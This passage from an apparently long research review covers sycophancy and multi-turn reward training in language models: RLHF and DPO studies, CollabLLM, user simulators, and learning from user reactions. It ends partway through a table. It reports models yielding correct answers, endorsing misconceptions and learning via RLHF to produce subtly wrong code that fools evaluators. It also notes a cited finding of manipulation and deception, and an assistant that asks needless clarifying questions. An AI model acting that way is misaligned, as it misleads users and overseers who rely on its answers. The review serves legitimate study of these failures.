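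The researchers therefore examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected a rater's choice with the others held constant. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature shifted a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped.

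This is an association in one dataset, using labels that another language model assigned. The preference is also fairly mild, since 6 points raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. Idealised training at an optimisation pressure of 5 would still raise a 40% rate of agreement to 69% if nothing else differed between the replies. But agreeing with a false belief makes a reply less truthful, and raters also reward truthfulness, so training could increase or decrease this kind of agreement overall.

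Sharma and colleagues found that optimising replies against the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it. When they used the reward model to choose among up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3, choosing from more replies made the selected one less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor its feedback on an argument to whether the user liked it. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

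The researchers then assembled 266 misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts for its high score, while the corrections offered no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than endorsements, although endorsements still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Much of the 95% therefore seems to reflect a preference for fuller answers, and the more worrying failures occur when the reward model or the person judging can't tell which reply is right.

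### Does preference training still make models sycophantic?

Several developers of open models now release versions saved between training stages, so researchers can measure sycophancy before and after the preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three such models in three ways. The first test challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second asked for an opinion after the user had stated their own. The third counted how often replies to requests for personal advice validated the user's emotions, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies before and after preference training.

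| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model's score after fine-tuning on demonstrations was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. But much of the demonstration data was written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have influenced the demonstrations too. The researchers had no way to trace that influence.

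Another experiment found that DPO had a larger effect on OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and tried 11 short objections to each answer. OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% after it. The type of objection may explain why the other test found such a small rise. Its rebuttals escalated to arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 gave way to them about 60% of the time even before DPO.

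Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to preference pairs that nobody had rated, which made up nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs. In these, the reply from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was labelled as preferred and the reply from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. The larger model also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, and swapping the labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

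Yet the pairs contain almost no examples of a model giving in. Preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. This rules out the simplest explanation, analysed by Shapira and colleagues, that the reward learns to favour agreement from the comparisons. Instead, the trained model seems to become more like the larger Qwen model in general, including in how it responds to pressure. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy even when no rater prefers agreement.

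DPO slightly lowered Tülu 3's rate on the same test, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained the model on preference pairs generated by the two Qwen models. The effect of preference training evidently depends on how it is done.

Studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions. In four families, misleading cues changed the base model's answers only 0.2–4% as often as the tuned model's. But *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave way to a cue 81% of the time and the tuned version 58%. The prompt format explains part of the disagreement. Four base models rarely answered correctly in a chat format even without a cue, and in three of those families,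 using that format reversed which version was more affected by cues.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, identify another cause of the confusion. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 7 to 1, and a user's suggestion multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 20. The model then switches to the wrong answer. If post-training raises the right answer's initial lead to 400 to 1, the same suggestion still leaves it ahead by 20 to 1. The model now looks resistant, although the suggestion influenced it just as much.

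In the 13 versions of open models that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training multiplied this lead (measured in log-odds) by 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on most tests. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training added a tendency to back down in conversation. When the user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept a correct answer. The released models dropped more than half of the answers where their lead was small, and 6% to 52% of those where it was largest. In Tülu 3, this tendency peaked after fine-tuning on demonstrations and DPO then reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

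The term "base model" has also become less clear. OLMo 3's developers added instruction data late in pretraining, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that one measure of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon afterward. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. A model can learn from preference-trained assistants before its own post-training starts, so it is hard to attribute sycophancy to a single stage of training.

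Sycophancy persists in small open models, and preference training increases or reduces it, depending on the training recipe. Researchers can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial assistants because their developers don't release the intermediate versions of the models.

### Checking what the user means

InstructGPT's training gave the model little chance to earn a reward by asking clarifying questions. OpenAI told contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which removed many cases where a question would have been the best reply. Each reinforcement learning episode also ended after one reply, so the training had the drawback of single-turn rewards described earlier.

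*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured grounding acts, the moves people use to check that they understand each other, such as clarifying questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. The researchers had OpenAI's models write turns in emotional-support conversations and compared them with the turns people had written. Newer models fell further below the human rate of grounding acts, and most models rarely used them at the same points as people did. The exception was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with an older procedure. Its rate of follow-up questions was 29.5, close to the human rate of 27.9.

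OpenAI changed more than the preference data between those models, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. The researchers tested demonstrations and preference data separately on open models and found that training on preference data led to fewer grounding acts. This makes it more likely that the reward was responsible, but the finding applies only to preference data from 2023. Today's assistants may ask questions at quite different rates.

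A newer result on a related fault is more favourable to preference training. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests for advice that puts empathy ahead of the user's goal. In OLMo 2 7B, one form of this fault appeared in 52.3% of cases both before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations, then fell to 13.8% after DPO. Preference data can evidently teach a model to attend to the user's goal, although language models did the scoring. Clarifying questions may still be as rare as before, because a reply can serve the user's goal without asking anything.

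### Convincing work and correct work

The people who judge replies can be wrong, and training can teach a model to exploit their mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared evaluators' verdicts with known correct answers and found that evaluators accepted incorrect work more often after RLHF than before. The experiment followed ordinary training practice, whereas an earlier demonstration of the problem had used a reward deliberately designed to be easy to exploit.

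In the programming task, evaluators checked each program with their own tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed all of those tests but were still partly wrong. Its code also became harder to read. It contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, which left evaluators with fewer clues that a program was wrong. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as training favours the errors that evaluators miss. Lang and colleagues' analysis predicts the same pattern when raters see only part of the work.

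Developers now use programs to score many coding and mathematical answers, so evaluators' impressions matter less for those tasks. But rewarding answers this way doesn't necessarily limit sycophancy on other tasks. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that OLMo 3's final training stage, which used such rewards, raised its agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 points from DPO. However, the same stage left sycophancy unchanged on the multiple-choice test from Blank and colleagues.

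### Training against sycophancy

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) lowered the reward for replies that showed signs of sycophancy. They detected these signs with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a property from the reward model's internal activity. Optimising against the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. Any such detector may also react when the user is right, and the penalty would then discourage justified agreement.

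Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction, placing a user's request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. The replies it selected were less sycophantic than those it selected without the request. This method can only choose among the available drafts, however. When the researchers drew 4,096 drafts meant to be sycophantic for each of the hardest misconceptions, even an ideal judge that always ranked truthful drafts above sycophantic ones selected a reply endorsing the misconception about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model.

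Cleaning the preference data did not reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy, and the trained model gave in as often as before. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full increase in sycophancy, so the signal was apparently spread across the whole dataset. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, but it doesn't use the contrast between better and worse replies, which is the reason for using preference data. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing both replies in a pair from models with similar rates of sycophancy. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of 23 models raised sycophancy much less than the Qwen pairs did, which supports this recommendation.

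Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy after training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and pushed the activity the opposite way while the model wrote. On 20 prompts that expressed plausible but misguided beliefs, an LLM judge's sycophancy score for OLMo 3 fell from 27 to 16 out of 100, and its coherence score fell by less than 2 points. The sycophancy scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 fell by 5 or 6 points, but with so few prompts those changes could be due to chance.

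A remedy can appear to work just by making a model stubborn. Yao and colleagues point out that a larger lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions. They want a model to keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, to give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and to yield more readily when it was unsure to begin with. None of their 13 models did all three, but for each behaviour at least one model did it or came close. Qwen2.5 Instruct came close on the third. When the user proposed a wrong alternative, it gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. A test in which the user is always wrong can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, so a fair test of a remedy must also include users who are right.

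### Whose approval, and how long a conversation?

The people who judged replies in these experiments were seldom the ones who needed the answers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors couldn't see where a reply would appear or what a customer would do with it. They were also working for OpenAI's customers, whose interests can differ from those of the people using their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform. The 85% figure therefore measures how often contractors liked a reply. The share of customers whose problems the replies solved could be higher or lower.

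Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions they were judging, so the researchers expected their feedback to be more reliable than feedback from people who did. If so, the results understate how much people prefer agreement when they rate replies to their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues would expect. Half of OLMo 3's preference data is even further removed from users' own judgements, because it uses the size of the model that wrote each reply as a proxy for the reply's quality.

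Most of the tests also cover only short exchanges. InstructGPT's contractors judged single replies, and the multiple-choice experiments on OLMo 3 and other open models add only one objection. Yao and colleagues caution that repeated pressure, or a first answer that includes its reasoning, might change the results. A model that drops a correct answer at the first objection could return to it when the user asks for a source, or it could invent a justification for the wrong one, but a test that ends after the objection counts both as the same failure.

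## Training experiments: rewarding the whole conversation

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu and colleagues calculated CollabLLM's multi-turn reward from simulated conversations. Suppose a user asks for help with some code, and the assistant drafts several candidate replies. A user simulator responds to each candidate as the user might, the assistant replies again, and the exchange continues for up to *w* further turns, a limit called the window. Wu and colleagues ran three such simulations for every candidate and averaged the scores. All the candidates follow the same history, so a consistent difference between their averages comes from the replies themselves. The multi-turn reward is

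$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\left[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\right].$$

Here $m$ is the candidate reply, $h$ is the conversation up to that point, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The simulator and the scoring program receive the goal, but the assistant has to work it out from the conversation. The score for a whole conversation is approximately

$$R^*=S(\text{final answer},\,y_g)-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+R_{\text{LLM}}.$$

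The first term compares the last version of the answer with a reference solution, $y_g$. The second subtracts points for the amount of text the user has to read and write. Wu and colleagues set this penalty at 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens in coding and mathematics and 0.1 points in document writing, where long texts are normal. The third term is an LLM judge's score, between 0 and 1, for how interactive the assistant was.

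Suppose a clarifying question leads to correct code in all three simulations, with 800 tokens and an interactivity score of 0.8 each time. Its reward is 1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4. If an immediate answer leads to correct code in only one simulation, with 1,200 tokens and an interactivity score of 0.3 each time, its reward is 0.33 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.03. About half of the difference comes from success at the task, but more than a third comes from the judge's interactivity score. The paper's instructions for this judge reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the reward partly favours asking questions whether or not they improve the code.

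OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user. Its prompt contained the document or solution the user wanted, along with instructions to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the conversation when it had what it needed.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without any human ratings of replies. They first had GPT-4o write candidate replies in 500 simulated conversations for each kind of task, then fine-tuned Llama on the best-scoring replies or, with DPO, on pairs of better and worse replies. In a second stage, the model wrote its own replies, and they trained it with PPO or further DPO on the simulated rewards for those replies.

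Other researchers had already trained models specifically to ask clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues cite Andukuri and colleagues (2024), who used supervised fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues (2024), who used DPO to teach models to identify ambiguous requests. CollabLLM's training can also reward a suggestion, an outline or an immediate answer if it improves the conversation.

### An example with code

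One simulated conversation shows how the choice of reward changes which reply scores higher. The user asks for a function that tokenises a text file (splits it into words) with the NLTK software library. Plain Llama immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes punctuation and very common words such as "the", which the user didn't ask for. The simulated user objects, but the final code still leaves out words it should keep. The CollabLLM model first asks about the choice of tokeniser, error handling and NLTK installation, and its final code passes every test.

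Wu and colleagues scored the two first replies in several ways. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, which looked more complete. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Adding the length penalty and the interactivity score put the question slightly ahead. The multi-turn reward put it far ahead, especially with a window of two or three turns, because the simulations then included the user's answer and the correct code that followed.

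Wu and colleagues made a more systematic comparison on the document-writing task, training models with three immediate rewards and with look-ahead windows of one, two and three turns. One immediate reward had the same three terms as the full method but stopped at the current reply, so comparing it with the look-ahead rewards isolates the effect of looking ahead. Looking ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity scores. Longer windows generally did better but needed more computation, so the researchers settled on two turns as a compromise. This is the paper's clearest evidence that later turns matter, though it comes from one task and a simulated user.

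### Results with a simulated user

The main tests covered three tasks: reproducing 100 articles from the website Medium, solving 600 programming problems and solving 200 hard mathematics problems. In each, the simulated user revealed its requirements over several turns. Wu and colleagues compared their models with plain Llama 3.1 8B and with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions and offer suggestions. The table shows results for the version they trained with online DPO, which produced the paper's headline figures. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference text.

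| | Plain Llama | Prompted Llama | CollabLLM | Relative gain over prompted Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 5.1% |
| Code that passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% |

The three relative gains average 18.5%, the figure in the paper's abstract, but the absolute gains are small. In mathematics, the model solved 33 of 200 problems instead of 25. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error. In document writing, the prompt added 2.8 points to plain Llama's score and the training added another 1.8. The version trained with PPO did better on documents (38.5) and code (14.0%) but hardly improved on the prompt in mathematics (13.0%).

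CollabLLM also wrote 8–18% less text per conversation than the prompted model. Its interactivity scores improved much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, from 34 to 52 for code and from 46 to 60 for mathematics. But training rewarded interactivity directly, and the judge gives marks for questions, so these scores are weak evidence that users would find the conversations more useful. The average gain of 46.3% given in the abstract is slightly too high because its mathematics component compares CollabLLM with plain Llama, which scored 44, instead of the prompted version. Using the prompted version throughout gives about 44%.

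### More questions, including unnecessary ones

An assistant that asks more questions isn't necessarily better at choosing when to ask. Wu and colleagues tested the model they had trained on coding on Abg-CoQA, a collection of questions about short stories. In one story, a child spends a weekend with her grandparents, and they visit the zoo. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child. The model was supposed to ask what the user meant if a question was ambiguous and answer it if it was clear. The test recorded only this choice, not whether the answers were correct.

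CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for plain Llama and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, where none was needed, compared with 10% for plain Llama and 4% for GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues emphasise the average of the two percentages, which rose from 53% to 63%. That average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight. CollabLLM makes fewer wrong choices than plain Llama only when more than about 33% of questions are ambiguous. But a missed ambiguity can be much worse than a needless question, for instance when the assistant is about to delete files. One would expect extra questions from a model trained with a judge that rewards asking, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

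### A study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant was randomly assigned a type of document (a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing), chose a topic and made notes. They then wrote the document over at least eight exchanges with plain Llama, prompted Llama or CollabLLM, without knowing which. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated the interaction every three exchanges, and the document and the whole conversation at the end.

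The abstract reports that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with plain Llama, or 15.6% compared with the prompted version. Wu and colleagues do not state the baseline for the satisfaction figure, but 56.9% of people rated their document "very good" with CollabLLM and 39.3% did with plain Llama, a gap of 17.6 percentage points. The percentages fit groups of about 60 people each, which would make a gap of that size borderline statistically significant.

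Ratings of plain Llama fell later in the conversation, while ratings of CollabLLM and the prompted version rose. CollabLLM was rated higher than the prompted version throughout. Participants liked being asked about things they had not considered, though one complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The prompted version drew a similar complaint, that it kept asking the same questions.

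Parts of the design favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants were told to share their notes gradually rather than all at once, so the assistant always started with less information than it could have had. They had to continue for eight exchanges even if an early draft satisfied them. The rating guide also mentioned useful follow-up questions in its description of a good assistant. Many real writing sessions start with a vague request, but people who prefer to give full instructions and receive a draft might benefit less than these participants.

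### Changing only the simulated user

CollabLLM was trained with GPT-4o-mini imitating a user, and real people may behave quite differently. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with the same judges, scoring guide and learning algorithm, and varied only the user simulator.

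The simplest simulator was a language model that followed Wu and colleagues' instructions for playing a user. A second version took the first message of each conversation from a real user and invented the rest. A third did the same and added a personality, such as impatience or careless typing. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the same underlying model on the users' side of about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. This version also started from a real first message, and it learned to predict what a person with a given aim would write next and when they would stop.

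After each simulated conversation of up to five turns, two LLM judges scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The judges saw a summary of the user's aim, which the assistant could not see. Suh and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations with real users in which the assistant writes the last reply. A different group of LLM judges checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements for that conversation. An assistant won a comparison if it met more of the requirements than the other, and ties counted as half a win.

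| Simulator in training | Requirements met | Wins against the initial assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a real first message and personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The two methods did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on the assistant's problem-solving ability, which practice with users does little to change.

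They also ran a study with 283 people on the same three kinds of writing as Wu and colleagues. For at least five turns, participants compared replies from two assistants, chose the better one and continued the conversation from it. The assistant trained with simple role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the initial assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the study detected no benefit from the training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the initial assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with role-play. Participants often described its writing as more personal and natural, though some found it too long.

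The study with people doesn't show how much of this advantage came from imitating users throughout the conversation, because the simple role-playing simulator also invented the first message, while the fine-tuned simulator started with a real one. On WildBench, giving the role-playing simulator real first messages closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two. Suh and colleagues did not test the better role-playing versions with people.

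### What makes a simulator useful

A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their best role-playing simulator with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, neither a significant improvement on the original 57.7%. When the simulators were fine-tuned, larger ones did produce better assistants. These met 60.7% of the requirements with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion, although only the increase from 14 to 32 billion was clearly larger than chance. A stronger model may just write more fluent messages when it plays a user, whereas fine-tuning lets it use its extra capacity to learn how people write.

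Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators not used in its training. The judges' average scores, out of 100, fell sharply for the assistant trained with simple role-play.

| Simulator in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
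| Fine-tuned on other users' messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants would have seemed equally good if a developer had tested them only with the role-playing simulator. Wu and colleagues' results on their three tasks are limited in the same way, because GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing.

Suh and colleagues propose such cross-checks as a practical substitute for testing with people. The table puts the best assistant first, but it also shows the assistant trained with role-play 12 points ahead of the initial one, even with the fine-tuned simulators, whereas people found no difference between the two. The same judges supplied these scores and the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that those judges score highly, a problem that a realistic simulator doesn't fix.

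Only some measures of how closely a simulator's messages resemble real ones tracked the quality of the trained assistants. Whether the simulator ended conversations at the right point roughly did, but average word length and capitalisation did not. The fine-tuned simulator usually stopped at the right point, while role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation. Even the fine-tuned simulator learned from people talking to the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. As training changes the assistant, conversations can become unlike any in those records, and the simulator's messages may become less realistic.

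The result that most weakens the case for multi-turn training is in the paper's appendix. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant with single-turn rewards, giving it the beginnings of real WildChat conversations and scoring only its next reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, more than any assistant trained with role-play and almost as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator (61.5%). WildBench tests one reply at a time, which suits single-turn training. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, but only by about 1 to 2 points out of 100. Most of the improvement on these measures therefore seems to come from exposure to real users' messages, and little from rewarding the whole conversation. Rewarding the whole conversation might have shown a larger benefit in the study with people, but Suh and colleagues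 did not include the single-turn assistant in it.

### Why the two user studies seem to disagree

Both groups trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator given nearly the same instructions, and both asked people to write the same kinds of document. Wu and colleagues' participants rated the trained assistant higher, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants had no detectable preference for it. But Suh and colleagues did not test CollabLLM itself.

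The two experiments used quite different rewards. Wu and colleagues compared the final document with a finished target, subtracted points for length and gave credit for interactivity. In Suh and colleagues' later experiment, judges gave a single score for helpfulness, based on a short summary of what the user wanted. Their scoring guide contains no penalty for length and no separate credit for asking questions. Wu and colleagues' training tasks also included document writing, the activity in their user study, while Suh and colleagues trained on general conversation. Wu and colleagues' assistant had 8 billion parameters and Suh and colleagues' had 3 billion, and the smaller one may have been less able to learn from simulated conversations.

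The choice of baseline explains less, because both studies included the model as it was before training. The method of judging could matter a good deal. Wu and colleagues' participants each used one assistant and rated it during the conversation and at the end, so an assistant could get credit for a question that led to a good draft. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn. A question may lose to a finished draft in that comparison, as it does under a single-turn reward. If the participant does choose the question, her answer becomes part of a shared conversation and helps both assistants. Side-by-side choices are good at detecting differences between replies, but they give an assistant little credit for steering the conversation well. Ratings from separate groups can capture that benefit, but they are noisier because some people give higher marks than others.

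This can't be the whole explanation, because side-by-side choices did reveal the advantage of the fine-tuned simulator. Chance may also have played a part. The confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9% is compatible with a modest benefit from role-play, and Wu and colleagues' result was also borderline if the satisfaction figure comes from the "very good" ratings. To separate the possible causes, researchers could train one model with CollabLLM's reward and both kinds of simulator, then collect ratings and side-by-side choices. The two studies suggest that simulated conversations can produce an assistant that writers prefer, but that combining role-play with a general helpfulness score does not guarantee this.

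### Newer simulators

Most projects of this kind have relied on role-play. Suh and colleagues count *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) among them, so it is also unclear how well its training transfers to people. Two papers from 2026 try to make the simulated user more realistic or more informative.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate particular people. An LLM judge was given a person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one generated, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the generated one was to be real. Higher ratings earned more reward, up to a rating of 5. In early trials without this limit, the model learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

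The researchers asked 360 people to pick the real message from such pairs. For chat messages, participants picked the generated one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained only by fine-tuning. A perfect imitation would average 50%, so 57% may mean the model learned what people expect a human to sound like. For Reddit comments, participants picked the generated one 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with the simulator, and Suh and colleagues' findings suggest that more convincing messages won't necessarily lead to a better assistant.

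In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulators that also evaluate the assistant. Before each message after the first, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. WildChat users had not recorded such assessments, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. On 909 other conversations that people had rated, the simulators' ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models of the same sizes.

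Using this rating as the reward removes the need for a separate judge, and it cut the computing needed for training by more than half. An assistant with 1.5 billion parameters met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements before this training and 41.4% afterwards. It did almost as well when trained with a separate judge, reaching 39.8% with an ordinary role-playing simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one.

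The choice of simulator mattered much less here than in Suh and colleagues' experiment. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, Suh and colleagues measured 37.8% for role-play with a real first message and 42.9% for the fine-tuned simulator. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and rewarded each turn separately, either of which could have narrowed the gap. They did not test the trained assistants with people, so the study with 283 writers remains the better evidence that realistic simulators help.

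### Effects on sycophancy

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues measured sycophancy, so their experiments don't show whether multi-turn training increases or reduces it. One of Wu and colleagues' participants complained that plain Llama "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", but this is a single comment about a model without multi-turn training.

The effect probably depends on what the conversation's score measures. Wu and colleagues told their simulated user to give wrong information occasionally. An assistant that accepts such a mistake in a mathematics problem will often reach the wrong answer and lose the points for task success. The score offers less protection in document writing, because similarity to a target article is a poor check on individual facts. An assistant could also score well on interactivity while agreeing with everything the user says.

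A reward based on the simulated user's satisfaction carries a more obvious risk. Naous and colleagues limited their simulator's assessments to faults that a user could realistically notice. This makes the simulator more lifelike, but it also means that an assistant can receive the highest score for confirming a user's false belief. Lang and colleagues' analysis of raters who see only part of the work predicts the same kind of failure. Suh and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, citing Williams and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate and deceive.

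Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model with the same simulated or recorded users, rewarding one for single replies and the other for whole conversations. They could then compare how each copy responds to users who are wrong and to users who are right. Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants, so others could at least measure how sycophancy varies with the simulator without training anything new.

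## Training experiments: rewarding what users like

### Turning reactions into training data

Developers of popular assistants can record users' real reactions instead of simulating them. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, but the Bradley-Terry formula and DPO require comparisons between replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method from 2024, uses single ratings directly. It raises the probability of approved replies and lowers that of rejected ones. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier.

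Users also react to a response in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, and in 5% the user repeated the request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

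These proportions depend on what counts as a reaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted rephrasing a request as a complaint, whereas Jin and colleagues counted a substantially reworded request as a new one. Automatic labelling also adds errors. When GPT-4o-mini chose among six categories, it matched the human label for only 49% of messages.

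Continued use is even harder to interpret. People may keep talking to an assistant because they enjoy it or because it hasn't yet given them what they need. In Jin and colleagues' data, 83% of the messages after the fifth turn were renewed attempts with feedback. A developer who rewarded long conversations would therefore often reward replies that had failed.

### Learning from complaints

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat users' messages in two ways. With user-guided rewrites, the model revises a reply that drew a complaint. For example, if a user asks for tips on saving money and then objects that the answer contains no figures, the model rewrites the answer with figures. DPO then treats the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. User-based rewards don't require a complaint. A language model summarises the user's past conversations as a short "persona", and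 a reward model uses it to score 64 possible replies to a new request. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a preference pair.

Jin and colleagues had an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, compare the trained models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones in the last five conversations of each of 100 users. They instructed it to rate replies as that user would. They also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions. For each method, the table includes a control that leaves out the information about the user.

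| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's replies | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
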